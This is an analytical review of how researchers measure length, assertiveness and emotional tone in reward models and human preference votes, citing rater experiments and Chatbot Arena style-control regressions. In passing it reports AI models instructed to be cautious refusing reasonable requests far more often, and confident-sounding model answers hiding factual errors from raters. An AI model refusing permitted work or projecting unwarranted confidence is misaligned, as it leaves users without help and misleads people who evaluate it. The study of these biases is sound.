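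Raters also disagree. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024), trained coders scored 800 texts for assertiveness. Individual coders' scores had a correlation of about 0.7 with the average score, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) used a certainty scale from 1 to 7 and screened 15 candidates per language with a trial of 15 answers. The researchers kept the six whose ratings best matched their own, then the three of these who ranked highest by time taken. Such a filter removes careless raters, but it can also remove careful people who understand hedges differently, whose readings matter if the aim is to learn how ordinary users understand the text. Even the selected raters reached no consensus on about 5% of the answers.

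Human ratings are expensive, so researchers often train or prompt a language model to imitate them. Ghafouri and colleagues compared several such scorers, including one based on individual words. The best at first was a version of GPT-4o trained on the coders' scores, which cut the squared error by more than half compared with earlier methods. To test it, they took explanations written by GPT-4, generated a less assertive and a more assertive version of each, and had 467 people rate their assertiveness from 0 to 10. The correlation between the scorer's ranking and people's ranking was 0.59 overall, but only 0.05 among the versions written to be less assertive.

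Some drop in correlation is normal, because answers within one group differ less from each other. But a correlation of 0.05 means that the scorer's ranking of the cautious answers barely matched people's. The scorer is good enough to check whether a rewrite made an answer more assertive, but much less useful for ranking ordinary hedged answers by how assertive they are.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) instead prompts a language model to rate assertiveness from 0.0 to 1.0. The prompt includes example rankings, some of which are odd. For instance, it ranks "Chances are slight" as more assertive than "highly unlikely". That order makes sense if the scale measures how probable the event is, since "chances are slight" may imply a higher probability. It makes less sense if the scale measures how confident the speaker is. Someone who says "It is highly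 unlikely that Sydney is the capital" is quite sure that it isn't.

Another approach is to instruct a model to write in a given style. Hosking and colleagues told models to respond either cautiously and uncertainly, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Ratings confirmed that the answers differed in assertiveness, but the instructions also changed their content. The share of answers that refused a reasonable request rose from 3.5% without an instruction to 24% with the cautious one. When asked how to make sloe gin, a model told to be cautious wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained regular gin instead. A reward model might score this answer low for describing the wrong drink rather than for its cautious tone.

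### Emotional tone

Word lists for emotion give each word a fixed score. Christian and colleagues applied two lists common in psychology to one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?": AFINN-111, which scores words from −5 to 5, and Bing, which labels them positive or negative. Word lists suit this task well because a one-word answer has no grammar or surrounding text that could change the word's meaning. For longer answers, researchers have to add up or average the word scores.

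This makes it easy to confuse a sad topic with a sad tone. The list scores a word for what it usually refers to, and that stays the same however the writer feels. "Died" refers to a death in a grieving letter, a police record and a history book alike. Suppose a list gives "died" −3, "sorry" −1 and every other word in these two sentences 0:

- "Your father died on Monday" scores −3.
- "I'm so sorry about your father" scores −1.

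The first sentence is flat and the second is sympathetic, but the first gets a more negative score from the list because it mentions the death. Similarly, "The wedding celebration starts at three" can get a positive score without expressing any feeling. Comparing answers to the same prompt only partly solves the problem, because one answer may mention the sad event while the other doesn't.

A reward model's preference about content can look like a preference about tone. Christian and colleagues found that positive words tended to score higher when the question was about the greatest thing, and negative words when it was about the worst thing. Words like "murder" are fitting answers to the second question, so their high scores don't show that a reward model prefers a gloomy tone.

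A trained classifier processes whole sentences and can learn that "not happy" is different from "happy". But it learns from examples labelled by people, and if they labelled posts about funerals as negative because funerals are sad, the classifier will tend to do the same. It may also be less accurate on kinds of text it wasn't trained on. Hosking and colleagues, for example, applied a classifier trained on Twitter posts to chatbot answers, which are usually longer and more formal.

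Arena, which runs the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, has a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sort the tone of the chatbot's side of a conversation into five classes: very negative, negative, neutral, positive and very positive. To separate tone from topic, the prompt tells the model to ignore the user's messages and how positive or negative the content is, so a calm report of a death should count as neutral. The model may not follow this instruction, just as a judge told to ignore length may not, and Arena's description of the method includes no comparison with human labels.

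Even a model that followed the instructions perfectly would give one label to a whole conversation, so it couldn't record that an answer began warmly and then became clinical. The classes also describe how the chatbot treats the user more than they describe feeling in general. Arena defines "positive" as friendly and supportive, and "negative" as dismissive, critical or frustrated. A sorrowful condolence note is supportive, so it probably counts as positive, and the label doesn't record its sorrow.

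Measuring emotional tone is different from measuring positive tone. On a scale from very negative to very positive, both ends are emotional and the middle is neutral. If a reward model gives higher scores to strongly emotional answers, whether angry or joyful, its scores could show no correlation with this scale. To detect that preference, researchers would have to measure how far each answer is from neutral, in either direction.

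### Six measurements of two answers

Suppose a user asks whether a cat's chronic kidney disease can be cured, and gets two answers:

- Answer A: "No. Veterinary treatment slows progression considerably without reversing it."
- Answer B: "I'm so sorry. It can't be cured, but I've no doubt vets can ease her pain."

In the emotion list, "sorry" and "doubt" are assumed to score −1, "pain" −2 and the other words 0. The tone classes in the table were assigned by hand using Arena's definitions.

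| Instrument | Answer A | Answer B | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 9 | 16 | B is much longer (normalised difference 0.28) |
| Characters, with spaces | 77 | 74 | A is slightly longer (0.02) |
| Phrase list that includes "no doubt" | no marker | one strengthener | B is more assertive |
| Phrase list that includes only "doubt" | no marker | one weakener | B is less assertive |
| Emotion word list | 0 | −4 | B is more negative |
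| Five tone classes | neutral | positive | B is more positive |

For each marker, two measures that both look reasonable rank the answers in opposite orders. If a reward model preferred B, one researcher could report that it prefers long, assertive and positive answers, and another that it prefers short, hesitant and negative ones.

Some of these disagreements are easy to settle. "No doubt" expresses confidence, so the list that matches only "doubt" is wrong. The emotion list is also wrong about B's tone, because it lowers B's score for mentioning the pain that vets can ease. Both length counts, however, are correct, and they disagree because answer A uses longer words. A human rater might also find the two answers about equally assertive, since A's claims are flat statements that don't need a phrase like "no doubt".

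Answer A says that treatment slows the disease, and answer B says that it eases pain. None of the six instruments measures this difference in content, which alone could lead a reward model to prefer either answer.

### When one marker stands in for another

An instrument is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. It can be consistent without being valid, like a word count used to measure how informative an answer is. A common threat to validity for style markers is that a measure of one marker also picks up another.

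In addition to the human ratings, Hosking and colleagues used the Twitter sentiment classifier as a proxy for assertiveness. Its scores shifted when they told models to be more or less assertive, which suggests that sentiment and assertiveness are related. But a text can be assertive and negative ("This is definitely a disaster") or hesitant and positive ("Perhaps it will be lovely"). If a reward model favoured answers with high sentiment scores, this proxy couldn't show whether it was rewarding confidence or cheerfulness.

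Assertiveness also varies with length, in a direction that depends on how researchers make an answer cautious. Hosking and colleagues found that answers written under the cautious instruction tended to be shorter and so made fewer factual claims. But adding a hedge to a finished answer makes it longer.

The way researchers vary assertiveness could make the same reward model look biased in two opposite ways. For example, a reward model might add 0.01 points per token, regardless of how confident the text sounds. If a cautious instruction produces answers of 120 tokens and an assertive one produces answers of 200, the assertive answers score 0.8 points higher on average. If a researcher instead adds a ten-token hedge to a fixed answer, the hedged version scores 0.1 points higher. The first method would suggest a bias against caution and the second a bias in its favour, although length alone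 causes both differences.

Researchers can better separate the effects of length, assertiveness and emotional tone by comparing answers of equal length, or by measuring several markers on every answer and estimating their effects together. The second method depends on accurate measurement. If length is measured exactly but assertiveness is measured with error, the analysis may credit length with part of the effect of assertiveness. This matters in practice because reward models may rely on several correlated features at once, as *Reward Bias Substitution* argues.

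Noise in a score can also make a real preference look weaker. If the errors are unrelated to the reward, the observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the correlation between the score and the real marker. Suppose assertiveness has a true correlation of 0.5 with reward. If the scorer's correlation with real assertiveness is 0.59, as Ghafouri and colleagues measured, the observed correlation would be about 0.30. If it is 0.05, as they found among less assertive answers, the observed correlation would be about 0.02, which is easy to mistake for no preference. A null result from an inaccurate scorer is therefore poor evidence that a reward model is unbiased.

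### What to count separately

Formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery often change along with length, assertiveness or tone. Each is worth counting separately if it can vary while the marker being studied stays the same, and if a reward model might respond to it independently of that marker.

Formatting usually meets both conditions, because a writer can turn a paragraph into a list without adding much text, and some users like lists whatever their length. Li and colleagues count headers, bold text and lists separately from tokens. Shinoda and colleagues count paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks, and also measure how much of the answer's wording comes from the prompt. Dividing a difference by a sum works less well for these counts than for length, because they are often zero. Compared with an answer that has no lists, an answer with one list gets 1, the highest possible value,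 and so does an answer with ten.

Exclamation marks and emojis are harder to classify because they are partly formatting and partly a way to express feeling. Arena counts emojis separately from its five tone classes, which helps show whether the words alone make a difference. But holding emojis constant removes part of the emotion, so it could underestimate how much emotional tone affects people's preferences.

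Studies of assertiveness, or of length in characters, need to measure jargon separately. Technical terms tend to be long, which raises character counts. Hosking and colleagues also found that people tended to rate answers in simple language as less assertive, so a reward model that seems to favour confidence may be responding to difficult words. Whether jargon is a fault depends on the question, so the labelling prompt in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* covers both whether the query is technical and whether each response contains jargon. Its prompt for lists also covers whether the user wanted one.

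Vagueness is different from hedging. "Exercise helps with weight" is vague but expresses no doubt, while "I think the capital is Canberra" expresses doubt about a specific claim. Penalizing a vague answer may be fair, because it gives the reader less information. If a study counts vague answers as cautious, that penalty will look like a bias against admitting uncertainty.

Flattery can distort measurements of length, assertiveness and emotional tone. One flattering answer in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" This adds words, sounds cheerful and contains "absolutely", which a phrase list could count as a sign of confidence even though it strengthens the praise for the user, not any claim about exercise. Flattery also needs a separate count because it can change the content. A flattering answer may agree with a user's false belief, but an answer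 can be warm and still correct it.

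## Experiments on human raters

A reward model may favour long or confident answers because its raters did, in which case any bias is already in the preference pairs. Counting hedges in chosen and rejected answers, or analysing votes on public platforms, can show which styles people choose, but not whether the chosen answers are better. Experiments can provide stronger evidence on this because researchers can change the style themselves and compare raters' judgments with a more careful check of the answers.

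### Errors in confident answers

Hosking and colleagues had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Each model received either no style instruction or an instruction to be cautious, assertive, simple or complex. Raters saw the resulting 1,500 responses but not the style instructions.

One group of raters scored the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group looked for seven kinds of error, including false claims, repetition and refusals of reasonable requests, and was told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. A third group rated assertiveness and complexity. Keeping the groups separate mattered because people who had just looked for errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely.

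The researchers then checked 300 examples of each kind of error themselves to estimate the actual number of errors. The table shows the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Style instruction | According to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters reported the fewest errors in assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The raters' figure was more than half the researchers' for cautious answers but less than a tenth for assertive ones.

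Raters' lack of knowledge can't fully explain this, because the same thing happened with inconsistencies, where an answer misstates something in the prompt. Raters can catch these by rereading the prompt, but they marked them in only 2.6% of assertive answers, while the researchers found them in 19.3%. For cautious answers, the figures were 8.5% and 14.6%.

Complex language did not hide factual errors in the same way. Raters reported errors in 4.4% of complex answers and 5.1% of simple ones, while the researchers reported them in 18.6% and 25.0%, respectively. For both kinds of answer, raters reported errors roughly a fifth to a quarter as often as the researchers did.

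### What the comparison adds to the correlation

Assertiveness also correlated with the quality scores (0.68), but bias may not be the only cause. Assertive answers may also be better informed, so a fair rater would often give them higher scores. Refusals could add to the correlation, since an answer that declines a reasonable request sounds hesitant and deserves a low score. Hosking and colleagues say that the direction of cause and effect is hard to determine.

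The researchers' own check avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the raters' impressions. If the raters had been responding only to accuracy, they would have reported more errors in the assertive answers than in the cautious ones, but they reported fewer than a third as many.

The check could itself be biased, because the "experts" were the researchers, who knew their hypothesis and could probably guess the instruction from the tone of an answer. If they searched assertive answers harder, they would have found more errors there. The samples were also small, with 300 examples divided among five styles, or about 60 each. The percentages in the table fit 6 wrong answers out of 48 for the cautious style and 14 out of 57 for the assertive one, which is too few to be sure that the assertive answers had more errors. But the raters would be right only if the assertive answers had less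 than a third as many errors as the cautious ones, and the researchers' counts make that unlikely.

Refusals also complicate the comparison because they were far more common under the cautious instruction. With refusals excluded, the remaining cautious answers may come from easier prompts, which could explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them. This doesn't explain why raters reported more errors in those answers, and the conclusions hold when refusals are included.

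A more serious objection is that the cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. An error may be easier to spot among three claims than among ten, so some of the difference in what raters caught could come from length rather than tone.

The effect of the missed errors on the quality scores is also less clear. In a separate set of 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most and factual errors much less. Raters may not care much about facts, or the estimate may understate how much they care. It was based on errors that raters had marked, so it would be too low if they missed most of the factual ones.

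Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that raters form a first impression of an answer and let it influence their judgment of specific errors. If so, a confident opening could lead raters to check for errors less carefully.

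Time pressure probably makes this worse. The study paid raters £0.60 to check a pair of answers for seven kinds of error. Their median pay was over £13 an hour, so the median time per pair was less than three minutes.

### Length and confidence as shortcuts

The psychologists Wood, Kallgren and Preisler proposed in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (1985) that people learn the rule of thumb "length implies strength" because, in their experience, good arguments tend to be longer and more detailed. People who know a lot about a topic should need the rule less, because they can judge the arguments directly.

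In one experiment, 120 psychology students read an interview with someone who opposed environmental preservation. The speaker gave three arguments, either strong or weak. The arguments averaged about 160 words in the long version and less than 85 in the short one, but made essentially the same points. One or two weeks earlier, the students had listed facts they believed about the topic and relevant things they had done, to measure how much knowledge and experience they could draw on.

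Among students who had listed the least, the long version moved opinions 1.33 points further towards the speaker's view than the short version on a 15-point scale when the arguments were strong, and 1.65 points further when they were weak. Among those who had listed the most, length made a difference of less than 0.2 points, and strong arguments persuaded more than weak ones.

The pattern fits the theory, but the statistical support is modest because the overall interaction between length and knowledge was not significant. Students who know more about the environment may also differ in other ways, such as how much they care about it. Wood and colleagues also cite a 1984 experiment in which people who seemed to be using such shortcuts agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three.

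Raters' motivation affects their judgments, as does their knowledge. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, showed students a magazine advertisement with strong or weak arguments, endorsed by either sports celebrities or ordinary people. The quality of the arguments had more effect on students who felt involved with the product, and the endorser had more effect on those who didn't. A rater who knows little about a topic and will never act on the answer has less reason, on both counts, to look beyond the answer's style.

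Speaker confidence is a more reliable shortcut than length, at least between people. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, tested the confidence heuristic, the idea that people express more confidence when they know more, so listeners find confident speakers more persuasive. In one experiment, pairs of students tried to identify a suspect among nine photographs. One student had a good likeness and the other a poor one. They could talk but couldn't see each other's picture, and both earned more when they made good decisions.

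Confidence tracked accuracy in this task. When people in a pilot study worked alone, those with a good likeness picked the intended face 73% of the time, with an average confidence of 71%. Those with a poor likeness nearly always picked another face, with an average confidence of 38%. So it made sense for the student with the poor likeness to defer to a partner who sounded sure, and the experiment confirmed that pairs used confidence in this way. The effect was similar when Pulford and colleagues had pairs communicate by instant message, so it doesn't depend on voice or facial expression.

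Trusting confident speakers works only if their confidence follows their knowledge and they want what the listener wants. Few buyers would trust a used-car dealer just for sounding certain. A language model's confidence can mislead even without any intention to deceive, because a hidden instruction can make the model sound authoritative without giving it any new knowledge. Raters who trust that confidence, as they reasonably would with friends and colleagues, will then credit the model with knowledge it doesn't have.

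### When people stop relying on confidence

People become more sceptical of a confident speaker when they learn that the speaker was wrong. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) reports two experiments on this. According to The Psychologist, participants judged two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible.

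MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people assume a confident speaker is accurate when they have no other information, but set that assumption aside once they can see how well the speaker's confidence matches the facts. This seems to require some sophistication, since in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited badly calibrated informants but children aged five and six did not.

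Even adults with plenty of feedback don't use it fully. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, with advice from seven artificial advisers. The advisers differed in accuracy, average confidence, and how well their confidence tracked their accuracy. In one experiment, participants saw the correct answer after every trial, for 54 trials with each adviser. They adapted to the different advisers but didn't consistently apply what they knew about an adviser to individual pieces of advice. The problem persisted in another experiment, in which the researchers described each adviser's traits outright.

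Raters usually have less information than these participants. They compare answers from models they can't identify, and they seldom learn afterwards which claims were false. Without a record of a model's mistakes, they have little reason to stop trusting its confident tone.

### Recent experiments with AI answers

Several recent experiments have tested whether readers of AI answers use the same shortcuts. These experiments measure trust, belief or agreement instead of preference votes, so they provide only indirect evidence about raters. However, they vary style more systematically than ordinary preference data does.

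The clearest evidence on length comes from Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was right. For 179 of them, the researchers varied how sure the model's explanation sounded and how long it was. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a statement such as "I am sure".

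People gave higher estimates that an answer was correct when its explanation was longer. Steyvers and colleagues tested whether the extra text also helped people judge which answers were right by calculating how often a person gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.50. The figure was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the barest version, and the analysis favoured no real difference between them. Longer explanations therefore made people trust both right and wrong answers more, without helping them tell the two apart.

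These explanations contained arguments as well as padding, so the experiment measured the total effect of length. The questions were hard for the models and the participants. The models got only 50% to 63% right, and in the multiple-choice experiments people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. Readers who know the subject might get more out of a long explanation, as the work on message length predicts.

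Confident wording also raised people's estimates, but this wasn't always a mistake. The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, scoring about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the internal probability, people's estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones better.

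More confident wording isn't always more persuasive. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people judge factual claims and opinions from 0% to 100% before and after reading an AI response. The responses had either little or much supporting detail, such as statistics and cited sources, and sounded slightly, moderately or highly confident. Detailed responses with moderate confidence were associated with the largest changes in belief. Highly confident responses also shifted beliefs, but led fewer people to switch sides. Raters may therefore find a mild hedge more convincing than "without a doubt". If so, a scale running from hedged to certain would miss that the most persuasive wording lies in the middle.

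The evidence on warmth is mixed. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. About half of the participants got neutral answers. The others got warm rewrites of the same answers, with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to explore the topic further. All participants could look things up elsewhere.

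When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with it (log-odds coefficient 0.72, p = 0.030). A participant with a 50% chance of agreeing with the neutral answer would have about a 67% chance of agreeing with the warm one. But the data are compatible with anything from a slight increase in the odds to almost a fourfold increase.

Accuracy on these questions was lower with the warm chatbot, but not significantly (p = 0.347). The two results are compatible because each question had four options, so a participant who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Warmth may also have increased agreement when the chatbot was right (p = 0.057), which would suggest that it made people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, not worse at spotting errors. The warm rewrites also added sentences, so some of the effect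 could come from length.

The same researchers found something different when there was no correct answer. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people read about a fictional city where experts recommended a budget for the risks of a flood barrier. An AI assistant then argued against the experts. Its arguments were the same for everyone, but the researchers varied its warmth and whether it related the arguments to the participant's work or hobbies. Warmth made the assistant less persuasive when it made no such personal references, and confidence in the experts fell by about 7 points less on a 100-point scale than with the neutral assistant. A warm assistant that did make personal references was about as persuasive as the neutral one that made none.

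Warmth had no detectable effect on trust or on final decisions. In every version, between 54% and 60% of those who first approved the budget later rejected it. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, or as if it was trying to persuade. Raters might react the same way to a cheerful answer about a serious subject, so there is less reason to expect the labels to show a general preference for warmth than for length or confidence.

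*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that showing people a model's reasoning, a summary of it, or an explanation written after the answer could make wrong answers harder to detect. Explanations that gave the case both for and against the answer produced the least false trust, and helped most when people weren't confident they could solve the problem themselves. Asking raters to read a case against each answer might therefore improve the labels, although the experiment didn't test preference votes.

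### Agreeing with raters who are wrong

These results limit what agreement with human raters can show about a reward model. A model that perfectly reproduced the factual-error judgments in Hosking and colleagues' experiment would expect errors about three times as often in cautious answers (7.1%) as in assertive ones (2.2%). According to the researchers' check, assertive answers actually contained errors about twice as often as cautious ones. Comparing the model's judgments with the raters' would not reveal this large bias.

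Testing a reward model on new votes from similar raters wouldn't reveal a bias it learned from the original votes, because the new votes would contain the same bias. Collecting more votes for each pair could even make the bias worse, because majority voting removes individual raters' slips but reinforces the mistakes that most raters share. Suppose each rater has a 60% chance of choosing a confident wrong answer over a hedged correct one, independently of the others. A majority of three raters will choose the wrong answer about 65% of the time, and a majority of nine about 73%.

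Comparing a reward model with its raters still helps to find where a preference comes from. If the reward model favours confident answers more than the raters do, something in its training has exaggerated their preference. If it favours them to the same degree, better training on the same votes won't help, and the developer has to improve the labels, for example by giving raters more time or choosing people who know the subject. To find out whether the shared preference is a mistake, someone has to establish which answers are correct without relying on the raters' votes.

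## Statistical studies of votes and reward scores

Most preference data doesn't include a check of which answers were correct. Researchers can use the votes and the text of the answers to estimate how strongly people's choices correlate with length, formatting or tone. They usually do this with regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one feature while the other features in the analysis stay the same. Regression can't control for features that weren't measured, which usually include the quality of the answers.

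### Style terms in the Arena ranking

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to users' votes, with one number for each model's strength in place of a reward for each answer. Li and colleagues added style to this formula in 2024:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + c₁ × length difference + c₂ × list difference + …)

The formula also has terms for headers and bold text. Li and colleagues fit the strengths and the style coefficients (c₁, c₂ and so on) together, choosing the values that best predict the votes. If c₁ were zero, knowing which answer was longer would not help predict the vote between two known models.

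Fitting model strength and style effects together prevents a false finding that people like length when the strongest models just happen to be wordy. If models X and Y meet many times, and X wins more often when its answer is unusually long compared with Y's, X's general strength can't explain the pattern, because X took part in all of those battles.

The original version of the post, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), gives the coefficients for three versions of the regression. (LMSYS is the research group that ran the platform at the time.)

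| Style terms included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had the largest effect of any style factor. If one unit is a standard deviation, the usual scaling for such comparisons, a one-unit advantage in length gives a model about a 56% chance of beating an equally strong rival, while the same advantage in lists gives it about 51%.

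These effects were large enough to change the leaderboard. With all four style terms included, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

### Why the length coefficient doesn't measure bias

Adding length to the regression on the same votes reduced the coefficient for lists from 0.111 to 0.031. Answers with more lists presumably tend to be longer, so without a length term, the list coefficient also reflected the association between length and votes. The length coefficient could shrink in the same way if the regression included something else that tends to increase with length, such as the number of useful facts.

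Raters who don't care about length could still produce a length coefficient like the one LMSYS reports. Suppose they vote only on useful facts, with a coefficient of 0.5, and an answer one standard deviation longer has half a standard deviation more facts on average. A regression that includes length but not facts will then give length a coefficient of roughly 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The coefficient of 0.249 could also understate how much people like length itself. If models ramble when they don't know the answer, longer answers will tend to have worse content, and people would have to like length more than the coefficient suggests to produce the same votes. It isn't possible to tell which case applies from the coefficient alone.

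Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give the example of an answer that works through a reasoning question step by step. The steps make the answer longer and may also make it better. Li and colleagues planned randomised trials to measure the effect of length directly. In such trials, changes in length wouldn't depend on how much the model knew.

Results from a second voting platform show how misleading a style coefficient can be. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat service that occasionally asks users to compare their current model's answer with another model's. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, and those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Scale AI fitted a similar regression with terms for length, formatting and loading time. Users tended to prefer longer answers and richer formatting, but also answers that took longer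 to load.

Scale AI suggests that users may associate a longer wait with more careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured confounder could also explain the result. For instance, a model may take longer on a prompt because it is doing more useful reasoning before it answers.

If longer loading times reflect reasoning that improves answers, correcting for loading time would take away credit that a model deserves. When Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering fell from 2nd place to 7th, while the ordinary version fell only to 4th. However, the reasoning versions of Claude models did better than the ordinary ones on difficult prompts. Controlling for length has the same drawback when the extra length makes an answer more useful.

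### Emojis and emotional tone

The platform extended its method to emojis and its five classes of emotional tone in April 2025, when it was called LMArena. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports how often answers with each tone won against the others:

| Tone of the answer | Against very negative | Against negative | Against neutral | Against positive | Against very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
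| Very positive | 57% | 78% | 64% | 55% | – |
| Positive | 60% | 71% | 59% | – | 45% |
| Neutral | 46% | 64% | – | 41% | 36% |
| Negative | 35% | – | 36% | 29% | 22% |
| Very negative | – | 65% | 54% | 40% | 43% |

These win rates don't hold length or the choice of model constant, so the regression is a better guide to the effect of tone. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. The tone coefficients were 0.029 for very positive answers, −0.026 for neutral ones and −0.043 for negative ones. The emoji count had a coefficient of only −0.004, so emojis seem to have added little once the regression included tone and length.

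LMArena also ran the regression without controlling for length and formatting. The gap between the very positive and neutral coefficients was then 0.088, compared with 0.054 with those controls. Length and formatting therefore accounted for more than a third of the apparent advantage of a very positive tone over a neutral one. Some of the remaining gap could reflect other features omitted from the regression.

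The sample answers in the post suggest what those features might be. The very positive sample answers a trivia question about an actor's dog in more than 200 words, with anecdotes and a list of sources. The neutral one fails to write the sentence the user asked for. The negative one tells the user that a detail in a riddle was unnecessary, then concludes that Sally has seven sisters when she has one. Users could have voted against the last two answers for their mistakes alone. Five samples are too few to show how common this is, but Arena warns that positive tone may be correlated with quality.

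The most surprising result is that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena's explanation is that some users ask for harshness, with prompts such as "Roast me", and vote for the chatbot that complies. This is plausible, even if such prompts were a minority. For example, if very negative answers won 90% of the battles over roasts and 40% of the others, they would win 54% overall with roasts making up 28% of the battles. Users would then usually prefer neutral answers in the other 72%, even though very negative answers won slightly more often overall.

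Roasts may not be the whole explanation. The post's example of a very negative answer is a blunt reply to a question about when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The reply correctly says that this never happened and calls the question nonsense. Someone testing whether a chatbot accepts a false premise might well prefer that to a polite answer that accepts it. Researchers could test Arena's explanation by removing the prompts that ask for insults and recalculating the 54% figure.

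The result may also be partly due to chance. The unrounded figure, 0.539964, matches 304 wins in 563 battles. Other totals would also match, but if this one is correct, the 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 58%.

Arena also concludes that people tend to prefer emotional answers, whether positive or negative, to neutral ones. The table only partly supports this, because mildly negative answers lost to neutral ones 64% of the time. A simpler reading is that users tended to choose friendly answers and sometimes chose very harsh ones. The regression can't show which prompts led to which choice, because it has one coefficient per tone, averaged over all prompts. The coefficient for very negative answers was −0.003, which could mean that users didn't care about harshness or that they liked it on some prompts and disliked it on others.

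### How the leaderboard treats style now

Style control remains part of the ranking. Arena's *FAQ* says the company uses the Bradley-Terry formula partly because it can easily include extra features such as style. An August 2025 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* says that style had different effects on answers that use web search, so the search leaderboard would default to the formula without style control while Arena studied the difference. This implies that style control was already the default for ordinary chat.

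Tone seems to matter less. In April 2025 the platform promised to add sentiment control to all categories soon, but the changelog, which covers method changes from July 2025, lists no such addition up to late October 2026.

Arena has also used this technique to correct for other biases. In May 2026 it added a term for voters' preference for the answer on the left, which it had found in votes from a new kind of battle. This correction is easier to justify than the one for length, because being on the left can't make an answer more informative. If Arena assigns the sides at random, position also can't be a sign of anything else about the answer.

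These corrections remove the estimated effect of style from the models' rankings but leave the votes unchanged, so a reward model trained on those votes could still learn to favour length.

### Weak correlations in training data

The pattern is much weaker in one of the best-known datasets for training reward models. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, analysed Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a collection of about 169,000 preference pairs. The chosen texts averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940. Being chosen was almost uncorrelated with positive sentiment (about 0.017) or markers of politeness (about −0.007).

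These numbers probably understate any effect of tone. The final replies in the paper's examples all have fewer than 350 characters, so averages near 950 probably cover whole conversations. The two texts in an HH-RLHF pair typically share everything except the last reply. The shared part doesn't affect the difference of 16 characters, but it makes the two texts more similar in sentiment and politeness than the replies are.

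A correlation across all the texts also doesn't account for which texts were paired. Suppose the sentiment scores have a standard deviation of 0.9, and every chosen text scores 0.03 higher than its rejected partner. The text with the higher sentiment score would then win every vote, but the correlation between sentiment and being chosen would be only about 0.017, because sentiment varies much more between conversations than within pairs. A comparison within pairs, like the one in Arena's regression, would reveal the preference.

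Oprea and Bâra argue that features with weak effects on their own can matter in combination. Their best reward model picked the answer people had chosen 72% of the time from the text alone. Adding length raised this to 75%, and also adding toxicity, refusals and similarity to the prompt raised it to 83%. But the added features didn't include sentiment or politeness, so this result doesn't show that tone matters in combination with length. It also measures how well a model predicts people's choices, and a feature can improve those predictions whether people favor it for good or bad reasons.

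### One-word answers in ten reward models

Christian and colleagues had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model gave some of its highest scores to "love", "wonder" and "hope", while another from the same developer scored "freedom" above "love". Overall, words with more positive sentiment scored higher.

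A one-word answer has almost no style apart from its content, so a preference for "love" is weak evidence that the model would prefer a cheerful explanation of tax law to a flat one.

The preference for positive words isn't evidence of bias on its own either, because the question calls for a positive word. When the question was about the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher, so the models were responding mainly to the question.

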